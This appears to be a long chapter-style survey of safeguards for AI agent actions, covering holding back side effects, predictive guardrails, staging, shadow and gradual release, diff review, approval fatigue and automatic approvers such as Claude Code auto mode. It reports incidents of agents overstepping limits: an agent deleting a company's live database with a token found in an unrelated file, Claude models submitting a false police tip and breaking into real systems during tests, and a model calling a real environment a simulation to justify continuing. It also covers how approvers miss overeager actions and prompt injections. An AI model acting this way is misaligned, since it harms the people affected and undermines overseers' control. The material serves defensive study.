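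In *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, a paper about making agents faster, Fareed (2026) sets out when a system may run an action before knowing whether it is right. At least one of these conditions must hold:

- The action changes nothing outside the system, like looking up an order.
- A corrected second attempt replaces the first, like saving a new address over an old one.
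- The system can hold back the outside effect until a check has passed.

Immediately sending an email or charging a card meets none of these conditions. The only way to try such an action early is to change it so that the system holds back the effect.

Cordon, from Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), holds an agent's outgoing messages in an "outbox" until the task ends. For each message, it stores the recipient, the text and a record of where the text came from, and the agent continues with its task. File changes go into a separate copy. At the end, Cordon checks the whole task at once. If everything is acceptable, it applies the file changes and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

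Checking the task as a whole can reveal problems that no single call shows. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating a service failure reads logs that contain a secret key, then writes a summary for its colleagues on Slack. Both steps are normal, but Cordon's records link the message to the logs, so Cordon can hold the message even if the summary doesn't repeat the key exactly. As with the data-flow labels in CaMeL, this can also hold back a harmless summary.

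Cordon's own evaluation used 45 workflows that each led to a rule violation. Without protection, the agent committed all 45 violations. Cordon stopped all of them, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14, noticed five only afterwards and missed 26. The comparison favours Cordon, because the workflows were designed around the kinds of violation it looks for and the stand-ins were simplified versions of real products.

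The rollback tests are more informative. In all 15 trials, Cordon restored the files completely and the agent could continue its task. The restore command in Git, the most common version control system, left a median of 73 differences because Git doesn't track every file.

Holding effects back slows tasks down. With Cordon, tasks took 31.4 seconds on average when a reviewer approved everything, compared with 25.6 seconds without it. If the computer crashes while Cordon is sending a payment, Cordon may be unable to determine whether the payment went out. It won't try again unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed, so a person may have to check. Once Cordon has released an effect, the user can only try to compensate for it.

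### Predicting the effect

A prediction can cover actions that have no preview and can't safely be tried out. An early example, ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024), uses a language model to simulate the results of tool calls, so that developers can look for risky behaviour without running the tools. Wu et al. point out that these results are the model's predictions, which may differ from what the tools' code does.

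More recent systems use predictions to decide whether an action may run. SafePred (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the agent proposes an action, a second model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then lists the safety rules the outcome would break. A program turns this list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent gets an explanation and has to revise its action and plan.

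In the developers' example, an agent setting up a Python project decides to change the computer's main Python version. This solves the immediate problem but may break other programs that depend on the old version. A check that looks only at the current screen would probably allow the change.

SafePred's developers tested it on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for such agents, covering prompt injections and the model's own misbehaviour. With SafePred, the agent followed the safety rules in 99% of these tasks, up from 87%, and completed 35%, up from 22%. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks through web pages, rule-following rose from 54.8% to 97.6%.

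These results are weak evidence about long-term foresight, though. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involved delayed risks, and SafePred raised the number of these in which the agent followed the rules from 41 to 44. A general safety instruction in the prompt was equally effective at getting the agent to follow the rules, but the agent then completed almost none of these tasks. The agent was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current models may gain less from SafePred.

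Wu and colleagues compared trial runs with predictions by having CAPER's approver predict a command's effects from the command and the files it refers to. Harmful outcomes fell to 3.9%, slightly below the 7.8% with observed effects. But because the predictions left the effects uncertain, the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, compared with 1.0% when it had the observed effects.

### A critical test of predictive guardrails

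Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied why predictions help in some cases and not in others. Their paper, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compares three settings:

- **No prediction.** The agent acts without a forecast.
- **Optional prediction.** The agent can ask a model to forecast the result of an action, and can ignore the answer.
- **Enforced prediction.** A gate obtains a forecast before each eligible action and can block it. The agent then has to propose something else, which the gate checks again.

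They tested four models as agents. On digital office-type tasks, the scores out of 100 were as follows:

| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, optional | Safety, enforced | Completion, no prediction | Completion, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
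| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The enforced gate improved safety for all four models, but optional predictions made two of them less safe. This may be partly because agents took the predictions as reassurance. In one recorded case, the agent received a prediction of no risk and went ahead without checking anything itself.

The enforced gate was less successful on simulated household tasks. The share of tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three models. The gate also used 6.3 times as many tokens as running the agent without prediction on the digital tasks, and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

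Zhao and colleagues then tested how well seven models could forecast risks in recorded tasks, up to six actions ahead. Several found far fewer of the risky actions when they had to look beyond the next one. Their overall accuracy often stayed high, but accuracy is misleading when most actions are harmless. If five actions in 100 are risky, a model that never gives a warning is 95% accurate even though it misses all five.

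Surprisingly, deliberately corrupting the predictions raised the safety score when Qwen was the agent. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised it by 3.5 points but lowered the completion score by 10.5. Reversing the predictions gave a safety score of 90.1, the highest reported for that model, but a completion score of only 13.7. An agent that gets little done has fewer chances to break a rule, so part of the benefit of a predictive gate may come from obstructing the agent, whether or not the predictions are right.

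Replacing the predictions with real trial runs didn't solve this problem. Qwen's safety score was 84.7 with trial runs and 85.1 with ordinary predictions, and its completion score was also lower with trial runs. This seems to conflict with CAPER's results. A likely explanation is that CAPER's advantage was greatest when a tool hid its harmful behaviour, which only a real run can reliably reveal. A trial of one action also doesn't show what the agent will do later, and Zhao and colleagues still found violations further on in the tasks.

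### The four refund cases

Suppose the refund tool has a preview that shows the order, product, amount and recipient without paying anyone. An approver compares the preview with the customer's message and the order's price.

1. **"Forty-eight" in words.** The gate refuses the call, because the preview returns an error. This requires the preview to validate the amount in the same way as the real tool. A model's prediction would be less reliable, since the model might assume that the tool understands the words.
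2. **480 euros.** The approver refuses the call, because the preview shows a payment of 480 euros for a 48-euro kettle. A preview that reported only that the refund would succeed would not help.
3. **The wrong order.** The approver can refuse the call if the preview shows a toaster and the customer complained about a kettle. This check works even if the agent never names the product, because the tool takes it from the order record. It fails if the customer bought the same kettle twice and the approver overlooks the order number.
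4. **The false claim.** The approver admits the call. The preview is correct in every detail, but it shows what the refund will do, not whether the kettle is broken. Holding the payment in an outbox would give the shop time to inspect the kettle, but the dry run itself provides no reason to do so.

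## Staging environments

A staging environment is a copy of the live system in which people or agents try out work before release. A dry run shows the effects of one action, such as a single refund. In staging, an agent can rehearse many tasks over days or weeks, which can reveal mistakes that build up. In a copy of the shop, the agent could work through 200 of last month's complaints on one set of records. If it refunds order A1182 on Monday and again on Thursday, the testers will see that the customer has received two refunds totalling 96 euros.

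The gate comes at the end, when someone decides whether to approve the release. With a coding agent, the program that passed the tests goes live. A shop testing a refund agent releases the agent itself rather than its test payments. The agent will then face complaints it wasn't tested on, so the staging results are only a sample of what it might do.

Staging protects the live system only if nothing done in staging reaches it and behaviour in staging predicts behaviour after release.

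### What a faithful copy needs

A copy has to match the live system in its data, permissions, load and connected services. Developers usually replace at least some of these with something simpler:

| Part of the system | Common substitute | Problem it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Invented customers with one order each | The agent picks the wrong order when a customer has several |
| Permissions | An administrator's account for every task | The live system refuses calls that worked in staging |
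| Load | One tester at a time | A clerk and the agent refund the same order within seconds |
| Connected services | A fake payment service that accepts everything | The agent pays twice when a confirmation arrives late |

These substitutes protect customers' private data, since staging systems are often less secure than live ones. They also prevent tests from moving real money through a payment service.

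Database branches make it easier to test on realistic data. A branch is a writable copy that starts out sharing the original's stored data and saves only what changes, so developers can branch even a large database quickly. An agent could delete half the orders in a branch and leave the original intact. After testing, developers usually rerun the update on the live database rather than merge the branch's records back, and the live data may have changed in the meantime.

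A code branch is a separate line of changes to a program's files. Several agents can work on different branches of one project, and nothing enters the main version until someone merges it. But a branch separates only the files, so if a configuration file on it contains the address and password of the live database, a test that empties the orders table will empty the real one.

### The PocketOS deletion

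In April 2026, a coding agent working in staging deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April.

The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes that it was doing a routine task in staging when it found a mismatch in some login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

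To do this, the agent needed an API token, a credential that lets a program use a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request to delete the volume that held the live database, and Railway's API carried it out without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

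The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its clients rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether staging and the live system shared the volume. It also quoted a rule in its instructions against running destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. The explanation fits the events, but the model wrote it afterwards, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

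Railway's reply differs from Crane's account on several points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet say whether recovery was possible. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* repeats Crane's statement, made before the recovery, that three months of bookings were lost.

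Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so one request destroyed both. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps more copies at another site in case of disaster.

Crane complains that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered narrower tokens, including ones limited to one environment of one project, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that the token in this case allowed far more than the work required.

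### What would have kept staging separate

Railway had safeguards that the agent never encountered. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect at once. Immediate deletion was dangerous for people too. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer reports deleting the wrong volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent.

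Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions would have the same 48-hour delay. The delay lets the owner undo a deletion if someone notices in time. It does not separate staging from the live system, because an agent with the same token can still request the deletion.

Cutting the connection between the staging and live databases would not have helped either, because the agent sent its request to Railway's management API, which controls both environments. The separation therefore had to come from the token. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the live volume, and the agent could not have used a powerful token stored where it couldn't read it.

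A policy gate could also have refused the request, but only if it covered the general web-request command the agent used. Crane similarly argues that the services themselves should enforce such limits, since written instructions to a model are only advice.

### Tests on real websites

AI companies face the same problem when they test their own models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that Claude took on real websites. In some cases Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others it submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around the limits of its tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

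On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model used the form there to say that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, nearly twelve weeks later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. On another government website, the model submitted forms when it should have stopped before submitting them.

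The false tip reached the site because the test ran on the live web and nothing blocked the submission. A form submitted there has the same effect whether or not the sender is part of a test. Either a gate that blocked form submissions or a copy of the page with no connection to the police would have prevented this.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes the tests safer but less realistic, because nobody can build a faithful copy of the whole web. An agent tested only on a few copied pages may behave differently on a real site.

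More serious incidents occurred in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, where models try to retrieve hidden data from a target computer. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

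The incidents were hard to find even afterwards. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test-run records missed the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million records found no other cases as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in its tests of Claude Mythos 5. The model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

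Anthropic now also uses a classifier to gate tool calls in its test environments, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier looks for attempts to escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent tests also found several faulty sandbox settings that models had taken advantage of, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

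### Models that judge whether a setting is real

Even a fully separate staging environment can give misleading results. With any software, unrealistic data or low load can mislead testers, who can reduce the problem by making the copy more accurate. Agents are harder to test because a model may notice signs of a test and behave differently. For example, if every customer in staging lives at 1 Example Street, a model might infer that no real money is at stake, whereas an ordinary refund program would process the orders as usual.

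An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could distort staging results in either direction. If the suspicion makes it more careful, it will look safer in staging than it is. If the suspicion makes it more reckless, it will look less safe than it is, but it will also be dangerous in live use if it mistakes the live system for a test.

Anthropic's September assessment describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, although it was on the real internet. When Anthropic later showed the results of individual tool calls to other copies of the model without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system.

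Anthropic also edited the evidence shown to the model at points within the recorded run, then restarted the model from those points. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. This suggests that the model talked about a simulation partly to justify continuing with the task. Anthropic had said in July that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it now considers that claim too strong.

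The other models in the assessment behaved differently:

- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica. It stopped when it realised the mistake, but in most of the reruns it continued.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often.

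Opus 4.7's error therefore had little to do with recognising a test. Better evidence about what was permitted made more difference.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure doesn't measure how often they would attack a real system.

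Testers can't find out whether a model has recognised a test just by reading its reasoning. Anthropic notes that models don't always write down all their thinking, and cites evaluations in the Mythos 5 system card, the report on the model's abilities and safety published with its release. Counting remarks such as "this looks like a test" can therefore miss some cases. Asking the model directly is not a reliable check either, because Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic said that no outside observer would see its answers.

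Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. None of them had combined conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real with a cybersecurity task that had no permitted solution. This is an ordinary gap in coverage, like a staging database in which no customer has two orders, and it could explain the result even if the model did not recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic has since added a test that combines the two conditions.

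All of this evidence comes from models that were told to carry out cyberattacks and ran without the safeguards of the released products. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, so the rates are weak evidence of how a refund agent would behave.

### Shadow running

The shop can make its tests more realistic by replaying last month's complaints in staging or by running the agent in shadow. A shadow agent receives a copy of each live request while staff handle the original. It may look up real orders, but its refund calls go to a substitute tool that only records them. The shop then compares each recorded refund with what the clerk paid.

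A shadow run gives the agent real data and the real volume of requests, with fewer signs that it is being tested. The agent needs a token that can read orders but not pay refunds. Otherwise, the shadow run has the same weakness as PocketOS's staging environment.

Comparing the agent's proposed actions with the clerk's actual ones becomes less useful once the two differ. If the agent would have asked for a photograph of the kettle and the clerk just paid, the customer will thank the clerk, and nobody learns how the customer would have replied to the agent. A difference also doesn't show who was right, so someone has to examine each one.

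### Gradual release

In a gradual release, the agent first handles a small share of the live work, and the share increases if nothing goes wrong. Unlike shadow running, this tests the agent's real effects, including how customers respond.

Suppose a fraction p of the agent's calls are harmful and the calls are independent. The chance that n calls include at least one harmful one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

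If one call in a thousand is an overpayment, a test of 300 calls has a 26% chance of including one. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 calls. If an agent that will eventually handle 10,000 calls a day is given 1% of them, it will make about 100 a day and need a month to reach 3,000.

The slow start limits the damage. In the earlier example of a 432-euro overpayment, the expected loss is about 43 euros a day at a 1% share, compared with 4,320 euros at full release. Someone still has to notice the errors, because a refund on the wrong order raises no alarm and the shop might increase the agent's share while the mistakes continue.

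Gradual release is a poor defence against a rare action that does enormous harm. The PocketOS agent deleted the whole database with a single request. The shop should therefore start by limiting both how many complaints the agent handles and what it can access, for instance only 1% of customer records.

### The four refund cases

Testers can write a set of complaints with known correct outcomes and run the agent on them in staging. The shop can then refuse to release an agent that makes mistakes, though the tests do not stop any particular live call.

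1. **"Forty-eight" in words.** The testers catch the error if the copy of the refund tool checks amounts in the same way as the live one. A substitute that accepts everything would hide it.
2. **480 euros.** The testers catch the error if it occurs during the rehearsal, because they can compare the refunds with the order prices. If the agent makes it only once in a thousand calls, they will probably need thousands of test complaints to see it.
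3. **The wrong order.** The testers can catch this error even though the payment succeeds, since they know which order each complaint is about. The test data must include customers with several orders.
4. **The false claim.** The agent pays. The testers can include dishonest complaints and confirm that the agent can't tell them from honest ones, which might persuade the shop to inspect returned goods. But staging adds no information about the kettle in a live complaint.

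## Review of diffs and approval of actions

An approver has to accept staged work before anyone releases it. For code, the approver usually reviews a diff, which lists exactly what a change adds, removes or alters. Approval can also come earlier, when the agent proposes a plan or a single command.

### What a diff shows and hides

Suppose the shop wants refunds to cover the delivery charge as well as the product, and a coding agent edits the refund tool:

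```diff
-limit = order.price
+limit = order.price + order.delivery
 if amount > limit:
     raise RefundError("over the limit")
```

The agent removed the line marked with a minus and added the one marked with a plus. A diff can also list changes to records, such as the refunded amount on order A1182 going from 0 to 48 euros.

A diff shows every line the agent changed but not why the agent changed it, so the reviewer has to compare the diff with the request. It also doesn't show what the change will trigger. At many companies, accepting a change starts an automatic release, so these two lines could alter the live shop within minutes. Finally, a diff can't show what the agent left undone. Every line in this diff is correct, but the agent never opened the file containing the shop's Cedar policy. That policy still limits refunds to the product's price, so the gate will keep blocking refunds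 that include delivery.

Some actions don't appear in a diff. While editing the tool, the agent might also have read the payment key or sent data to another server. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. To review an agent's code, 56% inspected diffs, but only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions.

Long diffs are hard to read carefully. In the same survey, 55% of respondents found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, from OpenAI (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), gives the same reason for using automated code review.

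People can also be confident in agent output that is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. Those who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

### Commands, plans and accumulated changes

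An approver can judge an agent's work at three points:

| What the approver judges | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A single command | The approver can stop it before it has any effect | Prompts are frequent, and the text may not reveal the effect |
| A whole plan | One decision can correct a misunderstanding before work starts | The agent may depart from the plan, and many details are still unknown |
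| Accumulated changes | The diff shows what really changed | The diff may be long, and any emails or payments have already gone out |

An effects report such as CAPER's helps with commands whose text is uninformative, but the approver still has to judge every command.

Claude Code supports all three kinds of approval. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, manual mode requires the user's approval for most edits, shell commands and network requests. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, and normally can't edit the source code until the user approves it. Another mode lets the agent edit project files without asking first, and the user can review the diff afterwards.

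Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People may read plans more closely, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting it is the normal way to ask for a revision.

Reviewing plans may also help with the problems developers most often notice. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or took the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding early, but it may not include the risky command.

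### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people stop paying close attention after many prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* first reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. Judging their care requires knowing how they respond to dangerous commands.

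In a study published on 7 August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

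Testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic approver, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode had allowed. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the setting may have exaggerated it. The testers had none of their own code at risk and may have clicked through faster than they would at work. The decline after 50 prompts may not be due to fatigue, since the testers who got through that many may have been the least careful from the start. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

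Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be protected from approving agents' actions too quickly. Among surveyed developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action this way, including destructive commands and access to passwords. These habits are self-reported, so the results can't show that reading diffs makes anyone more careful.

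Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had approved in advance every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes.

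### Approval by people outside software

People do better when the prompts are short, clear and few. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

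Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. The 59.6% is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the tasks were very different. Yan's prompts described each action in ordinary language, and participants should have refused more than a third of them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

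Participants also approved overreach more readily when the unrequested action looked helpful. Of those who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". They blocked only 97 of 245 overreach actions, or 40%. When a rule led to a prompt about overreach, they approved the action 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Part of that gap may be due to selection, since those who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. But the rules gave less protection than one might expect, because "ask" only postpones the decision.

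### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a second model, called the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, except those broad enough to let arbitrary programs run. It then allows most read-only actions and edits inside the project. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier.

In the original design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It did not receive the agent's explanations, so those could not sway it toward approval. It also did not receive the results of tool calls, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. But without those results, if the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up.

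Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

Anthropic has since expanded the classifier's input to include the project's standing instructions and whether an upload's destination is public. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the input also includes whether there is any.

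The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic's first published results show what the slower check adds:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
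| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The harmless calls came from Anthropic's own employees, whose work may differ from other users'. The 17% is much less certain because it rests on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to a forced upload that overwrites the shared history. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix so far has done more harm than good.

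Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own mode, the difference may partly reflect different kinds of work. Independent stress tests have also found gaps in auto mode. In tests by Wu and colleagues, who developed CAPER, 62.7% of tasks in which a tool hid its harmful effect ended in harm under auto mode.

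Auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every Claude Code plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Ten harmful calls in 10,000

A false-block rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but harmful calls may be rarer still. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 calls are harmful, and that auto mode's first published rates apply:

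- Of the 10 harmful calls, the gate blocks about 8.3 and lets about 1.7 through.
- Of the 9,990 harmless calls, it blocks about 40.

The gate therefore blocks about 48 calls, and only 17% of those blocks are right. With p for the share of calls that are harmful, m for the miss rate and f for the false-block rate, the share of correct blocks is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

This share equals the miss rate only by coincidence. If the miss rate were 9% or 30%, the share would still be between 15% and 19%. The share depends much more on how common harmful calls are. If 100 of the 10,000 calls were harmful, about 68% of the blocks would be right, and if only one were, about 2% would be. The quick filter alone would catch one more of the 10 harmful calls but block about 850 harmless ones.

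A gate can be useful even if most of the calls it blocks are harmless. A person who read all 10,000 prompts and missed harmful calls at the same rate as Anthropic's testers would let through 8.6 of the 10 harmful calls. If the person reviewed only the calls the gate had blocked, they would read 48 prompts, about one in six of which would be harmful.

Showing reviewers fewer prompts should make it easier for them to stay alert, though it may not be enough. In Yan's study, a third group saw prompts only for the ten actions that a model had declined to approve by itself. These included all seven overreach actions, and participants approved 46% of those prompts.

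### OpenAI's automatic review in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also has an automatic reviewer, but it checks far fewer actions. Codex normally works in a sandbox that lets it read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer checks only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as a request to contact a blocked website. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven.

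Requiring approval only for actions outside the sandbox's limits saves time, but the reviewer never sees harm done within those limits. If the agent deletes a source file in a folder it may edit, nobody has to approve the deletion. The sandbox's settings therefore matter as much as the reviewer's judgement.

The two products also give their approvers different evidence. OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, both of which Anthropic withholds from its approver, and can look up missing facts. It could check where job abc123 came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have planted. Neither company's approver receives the agent's hidden reasoning.

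Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions in their tests, and they warn that it does not guarantee security. Its miss rate of 9.7% is lower than auto mode's 17%, but the two are hard to compare because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones.

Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review. This is little evidence about which approver is better, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all of the attacks even without an approver. When GPT-5.6 Sol had full access and no reviewer, 19.0% of attacks succeeded, so automatic review seems to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have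 succeeded.

### Model approvers and an authorisation engine

Some approval questions have a definite answer because someone has already written the rule in a formal language. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, used such rules to test model approvers. They took 1,215 requests from public examples for Cedar and OpenFGA, an engine that works out permissions from recorded relationships, such as who owns a folder. Each model received the policy, the request and the relevant facts, and Jing and colleagues compared its decision with the engine's:

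| Model | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests approved (of 767) | Decisions matching the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 | 99.1% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 12 | 588 | 84.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 | 69.4% |

The best model wrongly approved only one request, letting Bob view a folder when he owned only a document inside it. Jing and colleagues did not test the approvers in Claude Code or Codex, and the examples may have been in the models' training data. But even the best model only approximated an answer that the engine computes exactly, so where such rules exist, a program should apply them.

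Adding approvers did not reliably help. When both Safeguard and Qwen3.5-27B had to approve a request, the pair avoided the one wrong approval but refused 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B alone had approved.

Jing and colleagues also wrote scenarios in ordinary language in which the same action is permitted or forbidden depending on the circumstances. For example, an employee may issue a refund while a manager's authorisation is active but not after the manager withdraws it. Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard judged all 160 test cases correctly, so they could follow a clearly stated permission.

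A gate can also look strict because it is broken. When the smaller Qwen model had to give its findings in a fixed format, 117 to 124 of its 160 answers in each run were unreadable, and the gate blocked those actions. The gate let through at most two of the 80 forbidden actions, but also no more than 13 of the 80 permitted ones.

Constrained decoding made every answer readable, and the gate then allowed 68 or 69 of the permitted actions. The model still made mistakes. In an earlier run with constrained decoding, it blocked a valid $75 refund by an employee authorized to refund up to $100.

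### The four refund cases

Suppose an approver sees the customer's message, the proposed call and a diff of the order record before the shop pays.

1. **"Forty-eight" in words.** A person may well approve the call, because its meaning is obvious. A schema should refuse it before it reaches an approver.
2. **480 euros.** The approver can refuse the call, because the diff shows a refund of 480 euros next to a price of 48. A clerk who has just approved fifty correct refunds may overlook the extra zero. A model that sees only the message and the call can catch it if the customer mentioned the price.
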